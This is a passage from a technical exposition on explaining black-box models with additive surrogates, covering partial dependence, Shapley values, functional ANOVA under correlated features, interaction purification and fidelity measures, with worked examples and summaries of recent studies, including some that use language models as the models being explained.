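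These curves need centring before they are added. As Tan and colleagues point out, each curve averages outputs of the whole teacher, so the sum of $p$ curves averages roughly $p$ times the teacher's mean. In the loan example, three uncentred curves would add up to about −6 for a typical applicant instead of −2. The correction is to subtract each curve's average and add the teacher's mean once to the total. Asashiba and colleagues subtract the average over the data, whereas Tan and colleagues' formula averages over the values that the feature can take. The results differ by a constant when some values are more common than others.

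Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. In a prediction, the features are the players. Let $N$ be the set of all $p$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the teacher's average output when the features in a subset $S$ have the values of the case at hand and the others vary as in the data. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

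The bracket is the change in the average output when feature $i$ joins the features in $S$. The fraction in front is the share of all possible feature orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With no features fixed, $v$ is the teacher's average output, and with all of them fixed it is the teacher's output for the case. The Shapley values therefore sum exactly to the difference between the two, so the loan applicant's missing 0.3 would be distributed among her features. Calculating the values exactly requires $v$ for every subset, and 46 features have about 70 trillion subsets, so software such as Kernel SHAP approximates them.

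The four-case example has only two orders. For the case (1,1), $x_1$ adds 1.5 if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, the same numbers the two trees produced. Its Shapley value is the average of these, 1.75. The table compares the three kinds of contribution for two cases with the same value of $x_1$.

| Case | Teacher's output | Student: $x_1$, $x_2$ | Centred partial dependence: $x_1$, $x_2$ | Shapley values: $x_1$, $x_2$ |
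|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 5 | +1.5, +1 | +1.5, +1 | +1.75, +1.25 |
| (1,0) | 2 | +1.5, −1 | +1.5, −1 | +1.25, −1.25 |

Adding the average of 2 to the Shapley values gives the teacher's outputs exactly. The student and partial dependence both give 4.5 and 2.5 instead. These two methods match because the four cases are equally frequent, which makes the two features independent. The next section shows how they differ when features are correlated.

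The Shapley value of $x_1$ falls from 1.75 to 1.25 although $x_1$ itself has not changed. Bordt and von Luxburg (2022), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, explain where the difference comes from. Any function is a sum of single-feature functions, pairwise terms, three-way terms and so on, provided that the sum may include interactions of every order. There are many ways to write such a sum, and a choice of $v$ singles out one. With the $v$ used here, the single-feature function $f_i$ is the partial dependence curve minus the teacher's average output. The pairwise term $f_{ij}$ is whatever the two features do jointly beyond their separate effects. The Shapley value is then

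$$\phi_i=f_i+\frac12\sum_{j}f_{ij}+\frac13\sum_{j<k}f_{ijk}+\dots$$

where the sums run over the other features. Each interaction is shared equally among the features involved in it. In the example, $f_{12}$ is 0.5 for the case (1,1) and −0.5 for the case (1,0). Half of that, added to 1.5, gives 1.75 and 1.25.

A student without pairwise terms has no interactions to divide among features, so one feature's contribution cannot change when another feature does. This makes the contribution easier to describe but, in some cases, less faithful to the teacher. If the lender's model penalises past defaults more heavily when income is low, the Shapley value for past defaults will differ between a poor and a rich applicant with the same record, but the student assigns +1.1 to both. A student with pairwise terms has a separate number for each interaction, which must be divided between the two features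 to get a single number per feature. Asashiba and colleagues give half of each pairwise term to each feature, which makes a feature's number depend on other features again.

The formula also shows that a Shapley value can hide interactions. If a feature has no effect of its own and takes part in two pairwise interactions worth +0.6 and −0.6 for some applicant, its Shapley value is zero. Bordt and von Luxburg add that different functions can produce identical Shapley values, so nobody can tell from the values alone whether a model is a simple sum or contains many interactions. Plotting one feature's Shapley values for many cases gives a hint, because interactions appear as vertical scatter. Bordt and von Luxburg found such scatter around the curve for age in a nearest-neighbour classifier trained on ten features of US census data. The scatter disappeared once they separated out the interactions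 of every order.

### When the three notions agree

Suppose the teacher is itself additive, $F(x)=c+\sum_k f_k(x_k)$, with every $f_k$ centred. When feature $i$ is set to $z$ in all rows, the other functions still average zero, so the partial dependence is $c+f_i(z)$, and centring removes $c$. For the Shapley value, fixing feature $i$ replaces its function's average of zero with $f_i(x_i)$, whichever features were fixed before it, so the average over all orders is also $f_i(x_i)$. A sufficiently flexible student can reproduce this teacher exactly by learning the same functions. All three methods then give feature $i$ the contribution $f_i(x_i)$.

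For the methods to agree, they must work on the same scale, usually log-odds for a classifier, and centre on the same data. The student also needs enough rows to estimate the curves, and no feature can exactly duplicate another, or the student could split the effect between the copies in any proportion.

SHAP values also depend on how $v$ is defined. The version above, interventional SHAP, lets the remaining features vary regardless of the values already fixed. Observational SHAP averages only over cases that share the fixed values. If rich applicants tend to have small debts, fixing a high income also shifts the likely debts, so the observational SHAP value for income includes part of the effect of debt. Bordt and von Luxburg prove that interventional SHAP recovers an additive model's functions however dependent the features are, while observational SHAP is guaranteed to do so only when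 they are independent. They also trained a GAM on census data about commuting and ran Kernel SHAP on it with default settings. For the feature they plotted, the SHAP values lay almost exactly on the GAM's curve, including its jumps.

For a purely additive teacher, the choice between a student and SHAP depends mostly on how much computation each needs. But few black boxes are purely additive, and the contributions the two methods report differ more as interactions grow.

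### Contributions and causes

A contribution of +1.1 for past defaults describes how the student calculates its prediction. It does not imply that clearing the applicant's record would make her more likely to repay. The teacher learned from past loans, in which people with defaults differed from others in many ways, so it may use the record as a sign of something else. Zhang and colleagues leave causal interpretation to experts in the subject, because the curves alone cannot establish causes.

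In *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used language models as the teachers. They simulated 20,000 patients with an age, a sex, a race (White or Black) and a blood creatinine level, described each patient in a prompt, and asked three models to estimate how well the patient's kidneys were filtering. They then fitted an additive model to the logarithm of the answers, so each feature's contribution multiplies the estimate in the original units. GPT-4's estimates were 15.3% higher for Black patients than for White patients who were otherwise identical, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's were 22.7% higher. For Gemini 1.5 Pro the difference was 0.8%. A 2009 clinical equation contained a race adjustment of 15.9%, which the medical profession has since rejected as scientifically unfounded.

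The students' race terms are thus informative about the language models, though wrong as a description of kidney function. Han and colleagues drew race separately from the other variables, so the terms measure the causal effect of the word in the prompt on the models' answers. They don't measure any effect of race on the body, which is why they are useful as a warning about the models. Newer models have since replaced all three.

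A contribution also differs from a sensitivity. The contribution is the height of the feature's curve at one point, while the response to a small change depends on the slope there. If the income curve is flat between 30,000 and 60,000, an applicant in the middle may have a large contribution from income and gain nothing from a modest raise. An applicant who wants to know what to change therefore needs the whole curve. Bordt and von Luxburg stress that Shapley values, contrary to common belief, don't describe the model's behaviour near the case being explained either.

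### Text, images and language models

All of this assumes that the features mean something to the reader. A reader can interpret a curve for "number of past defaults" but not one for the brightness of a single pixel, because that pixel shows an eye in one photograph and a wall in the next. Text has the same problem once a network has turned it into several hundred unnamed numbers. Local methods such as LIME work around this by treating each word or image segment as present or absent, but the segments of one image do not correspond to those of another, so they provide no common horizontal axis for a curve. Tan and colleagues restricted their method to tabular data.

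Recent work on language models gets around the restriction by supplying named features. Han and colleagues did this by converting a table into sentences. In another of their experiments, the prompts described 20 risk factors for heart disease, and the linear students showed that some of these factors had different effects on different models' estimates. Higher uric acid raised the estimated risk in GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and lowered it in Gemini 1.5 Pro, although the medical literature links it to higher risk. The student of GPT-4 was tested on 357,113 people in the UK Biobank, a health database. It ranked pairs of people correctly by risk 73.6% of the time, slightly better than two standard clinical scores. This tests the student's accuracy but does not establish its fidelity to GPT-4. Because the students are linear, they also could not show any threshold in the models' behaviour.

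When the inputs are free text, someone has to construct the features first. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 21 language models acting as judges that decide which of two responses is better. They asked each judge to compare the responses separately on each of 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. They then predicted the judge's overall choice with a model that adds up one weighted term per attribute, in log-odds. These additive models predicted about 82% of the choices. Their weights were stable when refitted on different halves of the data, and differed between judges. For example, one Gemma model gave more weight to following instructions than to correctness, and another gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

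Cao and colleagues write that the weights describe "the judge's behavior, not its internal computation", a caution that applies to every distilled student. Another weakness of the method is that the features are outputs of a language model. When two judges preferred different responses, they agreed on which one was more factually accurate only 64% of the time, so a heavy weight on "factual accuracy" may mean somewhat different things for different judges. Cao and colleagues checked whether this drove their results by giving all the students the same attribute judgments. The fit barely changed, and the weights still differed.

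A fixed list of attributes can omit some that influence a judge. In *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026) have a language model compare pairs of texts and explain how they differ. A second call groups these explanations into a shared list of features, and a statistical model estimates each text's score on every feature. The comparisons reveal only differences between texts, so these scores also need centring. In a test with 200 synthetic cover letters, the method recovered all 16 qualities it was meant to find. Arnaudo and colleagues also use the explanations to split a language model's overall score into parts for the named features, which shows which features raise that score.

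A feature tracks a quality if its scores rise and fall with that quality, but its name may describe something else. For example, a feature labelled "confident tone" can track years of experience, and its contribution would then mislead readers. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) includes a check for this. One model names a feature from its five strongest examples, then another model reads 100 further examples and judges which response shows the named quality more. The name passes only if those judgements agree with the feature's values more than would be expected by chance.

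*Gated Concept Adapters* (2026) takes another approach and puts readable concepts inside the text classifier, at several layers of the network. This changes the predictor instead of explaining an existing one.

### Questions that are hard to compute

Contributions can be read off instantly, but the answers to some other questions about a prediction are hard to compute, even for an additive model. *Additive Models Explained* (Bassan, Moshkovitz and Katz, 2025) analyses how the computing time for several of these questions grows with model size.

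One such question is which few features were enough to settle a decision, whatever values the others might have had. Suppose that the lender used the student itself and refused applicants above 15%, which is −1.73 in log-odds. The applicant's total of −1.1 is 0.63 above the cut-off. The lowest point of each curve shows how far a different value could have lowered her total. Age could have lowered it by at most 0.5, income by 0.8 and past defaults by 1.3. Only age can vary freely without overturning the refusal, so income and past defaults together are the smallest sufficient reason. Income is included, even though its contribution of −0.4 was in her favour, because a higher income could have reversed the refusal.

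This procedure is fast when the lowest and highest points of each curve are easy to find, as they are for splines and for features with few possible values. Bassan and colleagues prove that when the features are continuous and the shape functions are neural networks or boosted trees, no algorithm can solve every instance of the problem in a time that grows only polynomially with its size, under standard assumptions in computer science. This matters less in practice for explainable boosting machines, because InterpretML stores each curve as a table of bins that can be scanned for its lowest point. Bassan and colleagues recommend cutting features into bins as a remedy.

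Shapley values are easy to compute for an additive model when the output is the sum itself, at least if the model uses splines or binned features and the features are assumed independent. Computing them becomes intractable when the output is a yes-or-no decision. The cut-off makes every feature interact with every other, since whether a late payment changes the decision depends on how close the rest of the total is to the cut-off. The computation then involves counting the combinations of feature values that fall on each side of the cut-off. An analyst can avoid this by explaining the log-odds instead of the decision. If the decision itself needs explaining, rounding the model's numbers to a limited precision makes the count feasible for binned features.

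It is also hard to tell whether a feature could ever change a decision. A feature's curve can be visibly non-zero and still be too small to move any applicant across the cut-off, whatever values the other features take. Checking this is intractable in general when features are binned, because the number of combinations of the other features' values grows exponentially with the number of features.

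These problems are often harder still for large black boxes. For example, finding the smallest sufficient reason is fast for an additive model with binned features but intractable for an ordinary neural network. Distillation makes the search feasible, but the reason it finds is guaranteed to be sufficient only for the student. In the loan example, the teacher's output differed from the student's by 0.3. For an applicant with similar income and defaults but a more favourable age, a difference of that size in the other direction would be enough for the teacher to accept her even though the student is guaranteed to refuse.

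## Interactions and correlated features

As the four-case example showed, an additive student's curves absorb part of an interaction and leave the rest as error. The share they absorb depends on the data as well as the teacher, and can be most of the interaction when features are correlated.

### The functional ANOVA decomposition

Statisticians describe this division with the functional ANOVA decomposition, named after the analysis of variance. It is the sum of terms of every order that also underlies Shapley values:

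$$F(x)=f_0+\sum_i f_i(x_i)+\sum_{i<j}f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)+\dots+f_{1\dots p}(x)$$

Wassily Hoeffding gave a rule in 1948 for choosing the terms when features are independent. The constant $f_0$ is the teacher's average output. The function $f_i$ is the average output at each value of feature $i$, minus $f_0$. The pairwise term $f_{ij}$ is the average output at each combination of values of features $i$ and $j$, minus $f_0$, $f_i$ and $f_j$. Terms with more features follow the same pattern. Any two terms are then uncorrelated, so the variance of the teacher's output is the sum of the terms' variances. Ilya Sobol later used each term's share of the variance to measure how much a feature or group of features matters.

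For example, the four-case teacher from earlier sections outputs 0, 1, 2 and 5. Its contributions of ±1.5 and ±1 have variances of 2.25 and 1, and its interaction of ±0.5 has a variance of 0.25. The total variance is 3.5, so the best additive model could reproduce 3.25/3.5, or 93%, of it, which is the teacher's additive share.

Hoeffding's rule misleads when features are correlated. *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs* (2016) applies it to a teacher that is a weighted sum of two correlated normal features. If the teacher is $x_1+x_2$ and the correlation is 0.5, the average output at a given $x_1$ is $1.5x_1$, because a high $x_1$ tends to come with a high $x_2$. The curve for $x_2$ is likewise $1.5x_2$, so the two curves sum to $1.5x_1+1.5x_2$. To recover the teacher's output, the rule adds a pairwise term of $-0.5x_1-0.5x_2$, although the teacher contains no interaction.

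Charles Stone in 1994 and Giles Hooker in 2007 used a weaker condition that suits correlated features. Each component must be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its features. For example, a pairwise term for income and debt must be uncorrelated with every function of income alone or debt alone. Under this condition, the decomposition of $x_1+x_2$ is again $x_1$ and $x_2$, with no pairwise term.

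The weaker condition makes the components harder to compute. With independent features, an analyst can compute them in order, starting with the constant. *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures* (2014) shows that with correlated features, the curve for one feature depends on the interaction terms that include it, so the analyst has to find all the components together from $2^p-1$ linked equations. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) reduces the task to estimating coefficients by building each component from products of polynomials divided by the joint density of the features involved. Dividing by the density cancels the weighting that correlation introduces.

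### The closest additive function

Distillation fits only a constant and one function of each feature. With enough rows and flexible enough curves, the result is the additive function closest to the teacher in mean squared distance over the data, which is the teacher's projection onto the set of additive functions.

The student's error is uncorrelated with every function of a single feature. If it were correlated with some function of income, adding a small multiple of that function to the income curve would reduce the error. The student and the teacher therefore agree on average at every value of every feature. For example, the student's errors average zero among applicants who earn 40,000 and among applicants aged 30. The teacher's variance is also the sum of the student's variance and the error's variance, and the additive share is the student's variance divided by the teacher's.

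With independent features, the closest additive function is the teacher's average output plus the sum of the centred partial dependence curves. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, prove this in two steps:

1. If the features are independent, the others have the same distribution whatever value one feature takes. Partial dependence at that value therefore equals the teacher's average output among rows that really have it. After centring, this is Hoeffding's $f_i$.
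2. Every component with two or more features averages zero at each value of any single feature, so it is uncorrelated with every additive function. Removing these components from the teacher leaves $f_0+\sum_i f_i$, and what has gone is perpendicular to the additive functions. The remaining sum is therefore the projection.

When features are independent, averaging the Shapley values at each value of a feature also gives the same curves, because the interactions they include average out. The choice among the three methods then depends on computing time and estimation error.

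Both steps can fail when features are correlated. Partial dependence then averages over combinations that hardly ever occur, so it no longer equals the average among real rows. Averaging over real rows doesn't give the projection either, since each average includes part of the effect of the correlated features, as in the example of $x_1+x_2$. The student's curves instead have to satisfy a set of simultaneous equations, one for each feature:

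$$h_i(x_i)=E\Big[F(X)-h_0-\sum_{j\neq i}h_j(X_j)\,\Big|\,X_i=x_i\Big]$$

At each value of a feature, that feature's curve equals the average of the black box's prediction minus the constant and the other curves. Cyclic boosting approaches this solution by updating the curves one at a time.

To test how far partial dependence falls short, Selbæk and Hammer generated data with eight features, trained four kinds of teacher, and multiplied each partial dependence curve by a coefficient fitted to the teacher's outputs. Refitting should not help when the features are independent. In that case it changed the share of variance reproduced by at most 0.4% for three kinds of teacher and lowered it by 1.5% to 4.1% for random forests. When every pair of features had a correlation of 0.85, refitting raised the share by 59% for neural networks and 38% for support vector machines, but by only 7% for gradient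 boosting and 4% for random forests.

Selbæk and Hammer suggest, but have not tested, that the difference comes from how teachers behave away from the data. Tree ensembles return values they learned from real rows, whereas smooth models extrapolate and can return extreme values. The test also understates what a student could gain, because multiplying a curve by a coefficient cannot change its shape.

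### A product of two correlated features

A teacher that multiplies two features, $F=x_1x_2$, is the hardest simple case for an additive student. Suppose both features are standard normal with correlation $\rho$. The student's constant is then the teacher's average output, $\rho$. The student's two curves have the same shape by symmetry, and the simultaneous equations determine that shape.

At a given $x_1$, the average of $x_2$ is $\rho x_1$, so the average of the product is $\rho x_1^2$. Subtracting the constant leaves $\rho(x_1^2-1)$. This suggests trying a curve of the form $c(x^2-1)$ for each feature. The average of $x_2^2-1$ at a given $x_1$ is $\rho^2(x_1^2-1)$, so the equation becomes

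$$c(x_1^2-1)=\rho(x_1^2-1)-c\rho^2(x_1^2-1)$$

and therefore $c=\rho/(1+\rho^2)$. The best additive student is

$$\rho+\frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}(x_1^2-1)+\frac{\rho}{1+\rho^2}(x_2^2-1)$$

In *A Generalized ANOVA Dimensional Decomposition for Dependent Probability Measures*, the interaction polynomial for correlated normal features is proportional to the product minus the student, which confirms this result.

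The variance of the teacher's output is $1+\rho^2$ and that of the student's is $4\rho^2/(1+\rho^2)$, so the additive share is

$$\frac{4\rho^2}{(1+\rho^2)^2}$$

With no correlation, the curves are flat and the share is 0. At $\rho=0.5$ the curves are $0.4(x^2-1)$ and the share is 0.64, and at $\rho=0.8$ the share is 0.95. The share rises because positively correlated features usually have the same sign, so their product is usually positive, and usually large when either feature is far from zero. The sum of two U-shaped curves can approximate that pattern. Only the data differ between these cases, not the teacher, so a close match between student and teacher does not show that the teacher is nearly additive.

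The next table compares the student at $\rho=0.5$ with three other ways of drawing one curve per feature. Each method adds its two curves to the teacher's average output of 0.5.

| Method | Curve for each feature | Share of variance reproduced | Prediction at (2,2) | Prediction at (2,−2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive student | $0.4(x^2-1)$ | 0.64 | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Average output among real rows, centred | $0.5(x^2-1)$ | 0.60 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
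| Averaged Shapley values | $0.25(x^2-1)$ | 0.55 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Centred partial dependence | flat | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The teacher outputs 4 at (2,2) and −4 at (2,−2). Each method gives the same value at both points, because each curve depends on only one feature and the curves for $x_2$ are symmetrical around zero. The student is closer to the teacher at (2,2) because it minimises the average error, and cases near (2,2) are about 200 times as common as cases near (2,−2).

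All four curves are calculated correctly. The partial dependence curve is flat because changing $x_1$ while drawing $x_2$ from the whole population has no effect on average. The student's curve is U-shaped because outputs are higher among real cases with extreme values. Moving one applicant's $x_1$ from 0 to 2 would lower the teacher's output if that applicant's $x_2$ is negative, so the U-shape does not mean that this change would raise the output for every applicant.

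With a third feature, the student can have a steep curve for a feature that the teacher ignores. Suppose all three features take the values −1 and 1, and $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent and take each value equally often. The teacher again outputs $x_1x_2$, and $x_3$ equals that product in 95% of rows. In a lender's data, $x_3$ might be a flag that staff set by a rule combining two other features. The best additive student predicts $0.9x_3$, has flat curves for $x_1$ and $x_2$, and reproduces 81% of the variance in the teacher's output. The teacher's partial dependence curve for $x_3$ is flat, which correctly shows that the teacher doesn't respond to it.

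The functional ANOVA also assigns no effect to $x_3$ here. Its pairwise term for $x_1$ and $x_2$ must be uncorrelated with functions of either feature alone, but it may be correlated with functions of $x_3$. With three or more correlated features, the curves of an additive student can therefore differ from the functional ANOVA's single-feature terms. Adding the right pairwise term to the student removes the false curve for $x_3$.

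### Two tests by Tan and colleagues

Tan and colleagues checked what additive explanations do with interactions by using a formula whose terms they knew:

$$F_2(x)=F_1(x)+x_1x_2+|x_3|^{2|x_4|}+\sec(x_3x_5x_6)$$

$F_1$ is a sum of single-feature functions of $x_1$ to $x_8$, including $\exp(-2x_4^2)$. The features were independent and uniform between −1 and 1, and two more features had no effect on $F_1$. Tan and colleagues trained a neural network on 50,000 samples and compared three explanations of it: a tree-based additive student, partial dependence, and averaged Shapley values.

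Each feature has two reference curves. The main effect is the part of the formula that contains only that feature, and the total effect adds the average of each interaction that involves it. For $x_4$, the main effect is $\exp(-2x_4^2)$, and the interaction with $x_3$ adds $1/(2|x_4|+1)$ on average, which is 1 when $x_4$ is zero and falls to 1/3 at the ends of the range. The total effect is therefore higher than the main effect and has a sharper peak. For $x_1$ and $x_2$, the two curves are identical because their interaction, $x_1x_2$, averages zero at every value of either feature.

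All three explanations absorbed the interactions much as the total effects predict. This was clearest for $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, whose curves looked more like the total effects than the main effects. The curves for $x_1$ and $x_2$ showed no trace of their interaction, so a reader would have no reason to suspect it. Because the features were independent, the projection result implies that all three methods were estimating the same curves. The small differences probably came from estimation, such as the steps that trees introduce. Tan and colleagues concluded instead that the methods allocate interactions slightly differently and that all the allocations are valid.

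Tan and colleagues' second test used real bicycle-rental data, in which temperature and "feeling temperature" have a correlation of 0.988. They doubled rentals wherever the temperature was between 15 and 18, left feeling temperature unchanged, then retrained the network and distilled it again. The new temperature curve had a bump in the altered range, as expected, but so did the curve for feeling temperature. For comparison, they also raised rentals by 1.0 where humidity was between 55 and 65. Humidity's strongest correlation with another feature is only 0.346, and they reported no bump in any other feature's curve from that change.

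The experiment can't show whether the second bump came from the network or the student. The network may have learned to use feeling temperature as a substitute for temperature, in which case the student reproduced its behaviour correctly. Or the network may have used temperature alone, and the student split the effect between two nearly identical features. One could query the network with temperature changed and feeling temperature held fixed, but the training data contain few such rows, so the outputs would depend on how the network extrapolates.

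Asashiba and colleagues studied extrapolation in a simulation. They generated two features with a correlation of about 0.97 and an outcome equal to $x_1+x_2^2$ plus noise, and trained a small neural network on 200 rows. Over 50 repetitions, the networks matched the true function where there were data but not necessarily elsewhere. The partial dependence curves included the extrapolated outputs and departed from the true curves. The midr student's curves stayed close to the true curves in every repetition, as did those from accumulated local effects, a method that adds up the teacher's responses to small changes within the data.

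Two teachers that make the same predictions on realistic cases get the same midr student, however much they differ on unrealistic ones. Asashiba and colleagues call this property pragmatic stability. It makes the student useful for describing how a lender's model treats its ordinary applicants. But an auditor can't use the student to learn how the model would treat an unusual applicant, such as a rich one with no credit history, unless the training rows include similar people.

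### When several sets of curves fit equally well

Even the best additive fit may not determine a unique curve for each feature. Concurvity, the analogue of collinearity in linear regression, occurs when a sum of curves for other features can exactly or nearly reproduce a curve for one feature. In the extreme case, features are exact copies of each other, and their curves can share an effect in any proportion.

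Temperature and feeling temperature are nearly identical. Suppose temperature has a straight-line effect of 100 rentals per standard deviation. Moving the whole effect to the curve for feeling temperature would typically change a prediction by only about 15 rentals. A student could do this with little loss of fidelity, but readers would draw quite different conclusions about which feature matters. A large enough set of rows can reveal even such small differences, but with fewer rows the teacher's interactions can easily hide them.

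Mathematicians have found conditions that guarantee a unique decomposition. Ferrere and colleagues require the density to stay above some positive minimum for every combination of feature values within the features' ranges. *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables* (2011) requires, roughly, that no combination be too rare compared with how often it would occur if the features were independent. Real tabular data often break both conditions because some combinations never occur. The curves may still be unique then, but the theorems don't guarantee it. Even a unique solution can be unstable when features are nearly copies of each other.

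If two columns are identical, midr's rule of choosing the smallest sum of squared contributions gives each of them half of the effect. This makes the explanation reproducible, but the equal split is a convention, and the student divides the effect this way even if the teacher uses only one of the columns. For columns that are merely close, like the two temperatures, the rule normally has no effect because there is no exact tie. It is safer to read the two curves together. Adding their heights at matching values of temperature and feeling temperature gives a combined effect that hardly changes when the effect is divided differently between them.

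### Moving effects between curves and pairwise terms

Pairwise terms are ambiguous in another way, even when features are independent. The heat map for two features can include an effect of one feature alone, so that effect can move from the feature's curve to the heat map without changing any prediction. *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA* (Lengerich, Tan and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with four models of two yes-or-no features that seem to contain different interactions but always return the same outputs.

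The four-case teacher also has several such descriptions. The table shows how much each description adds when a feature changes from 0 to 1, excluding the pairwise term. All three give the outputs 0, 1, 2 and 5 with the right constant.

| Description | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Pairwise term |
|---|---|---|---|
| "And" | 2 | 1 | +2 if both features are 1 |
| "Or" | 4 | 3 | −2 if at least one feature is 1 |
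| Purified | 3 | 2 | +0.5 if the features are equal, −0.5 if they differ |

A reader would conclude from the "and" version that the features reinforce each other, and from the "or" version that they partly replace each other. The effect of $x_1$ is twice as large in one version as in the other.

The same freedom exists for continuous features. The function $x_1+x_2+x_1x_2$ can be written as $(x_1+1)(x_2+1)-1$, a pairwise term plus a constant, with no single-feature effects. Lengerich and colleagues point out that centring the features does not remove this freedom. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are correlated normal features with mean zero, their product $x_1x_2$ still contains two U-shaped curves, one in each feature.

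Purification removes from the pairwise terms everything that a single-feature curve can express, without changing any prediction. It calculates the average of each row of a heat map, weighting each cell by how common it is. It subtracts that average from the row and adds it to the corresponding feature's curve, then does the same for the columns. Adjusting the columns can make the row averages nonzero again, so it repeats both steps until every row and column averages zero. Finally, it moves the average of each curve into the constant.

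In the "and" version, the pairwise term is 2 when both features are 1 and 0 otherwise. If the four cases are equally frequent, the row for $x_1=1$ averages 1. Moving that average into the effect of $x_1$ raises the effect from 2 to 3 and leaves −1 and 1 in the row. The columns now average −0.5 and 0.5, and moving those averages into the effect of $x_2$ raises it from 1 to 2. The remaining pairwise term is 0.5 where the features are equal and −0.5 where they differ, which is the purified version in the table. The "or" version gives the same result.

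A single pass is enough here because the cells have equal weights. For other weights, Lengerich and colleagues prove that the amount left to move at least halves at each step. Tan and colleagues recount that, in intensive-care records, purification considerably changed the curve for blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function that appeared in many interactions. Lengerich and colleagues also found large changes in boosted trees with two levels of splits, because training such trees does not favour single-feature effects over interactions.

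The purified effects depend on the weights. If 70% of cases were (0,0) and 10% fell in each of the other three cells, the purified effect of $x_1$ in the example would be about 2.7 instead of 3. Lengerich and colleagues tried uniform weights, the observed frequencies, and a mixture of the two, and found the choice sometimes changed the effects dramatically. They recommend using the true distribution of the data, which is hard to estimate for rare combinations. Anyone publishing purified curves should therefore say which distribution they used.

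midr's centring conditions already keep single-feature effects out of the pairwise terms. An explanation made with another method can be purified afterwards. Neither approach settles how two nearly identical features should share a single-feature effect, because moving that effect between their curves leaves the pairwise terms untouched.

### Models that are additive within regions

Another way to handle an interaction is to draw several curves for the same feature and state when each applies. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes a class of models called CALMs that do this. In its model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day has one curve for working days and another for days off. At 8 am, the hour contributes +246 rentals on a working day and −122 on a day off. A prediction is still a sum of one number per feature,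 but simple rules about the other features determine which curve each number comes from.

For the product $x_1x_2$ with uncorrelated normal features, a single split on the sign of $x_2$ gives two curves for $x_1$. These are straight lines with slopes of about 0.8 for positive $x_2$ and −0.8 for negative $x_2$. They reproduce 64% of the teacher's variance, while ordinary additive curves reproduce none. At (2,−2) the prediction is −1.6, which has the right sign but is still far from the teacher's −4.

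The training procedure uses a black-box model to find the regions. It varies one feature in each row while holding the others fixed, which gives a response curve for that row. If the curves have the same shape, the feature does not interact with the others. If they differ, a small decision tree uses other features to split the rows into regions where the curves are more alike. The procedure keeps only the trees that noticeably improve an additive approximation of the black box, then fits the final curves to the true outcomes. The resulting model replaces the black box as a predictor. To explain a particular black box, an analyst could keep the regions and fit the curves to that model's outputs instead.

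Three synthetic problems show which interactions suit this approach. The table gives the share of the outcome's variance that each model explained on held-out rows.

| Interaction | Additive model | With pairwise terms | Regional curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The curve of $x_3$ changes with the sign of $x_2$ | 0.73 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| The curve of $x_3$ changes with the signs of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
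| A smooth function of $x_2$ multiplied by one of $x_3$ | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

Regional curves did much better than pairwise terms on the three-feature interaction, but slightly worse on the smooth product, which they can only approximate in steps. On 24 real datasets, CALMs were more accurate than an additive explainable boosting machine on 11 and tied with it on 13, but compared with the version with pairwise terms, they were more accurate on only 1, tied on 12 and less accurate on 11. However, CALMs were smaller, adding about eight curves on average, while the pairwise version added about 15 heat maps.

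With regional curves, unlike ordinary additive curves, changing one feature can also switch the curves used for others. In the bicycle model, moving from 6 to 7 am switches the curves for temperature and year, which adds between 36 and 334 rentals that the curve for hour does not show. The plots mark such points with a dotted line, so a feature that affects many others has many dotted lines in its plot.

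Correlation can also distort the regions. By default, the search varies one feature while keeping the rest of the row fixed, so it can query the black box on the same unrealistic combinations that distort partial dependence. For strongly correlated features, the paper recommends a version that uses local changes within the data.

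## Measuring fidelity

An additive student explains its teacher only to the extent that their outputs agree. *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI* (2026) defines fidelity as this agreement under a stated distribution of cases, which may differ from the student's training distribution.

Let $S(x^t)$ be the student's output on test row $t$, and $\bar F$ the teacher's average output over the $T$ test rows. The root mean squared error is

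$$\text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big(F(x^t)-S(x^t)\big)^2}$$

This is the typical distance between student and teacher that earlier sections quoted, in the units of the teacher's output. R² removes the units by dividing the squared error by the teacher's own variation:

$$R^2=1-\frac{\sum_{t}\big(F(x^t)-S(x^t)\big)^2}{\sum_{t}\big(F(x^t)-\bar F\big)^2}$$

R² is 1 when the student matches the teacher perfectly, 0 when it does no better than always predicting the teacher's average, and negative when it does worse. The midr package of Asashiba and colleagues reports $1-R^2$ as the "uninterpreted variation ratio". When the teacher's output is compared with a cut-off to make a decision, the analyst can also count how often the student and teacher fall on the same side of it.

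The table shows these measures for the four-case teacher, which outputs 0, 1, 2 and 5. The additive student predicts −0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 4.5. For comparison, the last column gives the scores of a model that always predicts the teacher's average of 2.

| Measure | Additive student | Constant |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE | 0.5 | 1.87 |
| R² | 0.93 | 0 |
| Uninterpreted variation ratio | 0.07 | 1 |
| Same decision, cut-off at 3.5 | 100% | 75% |
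| Same decision, cut-off at 1.2 | 75% | 50% |

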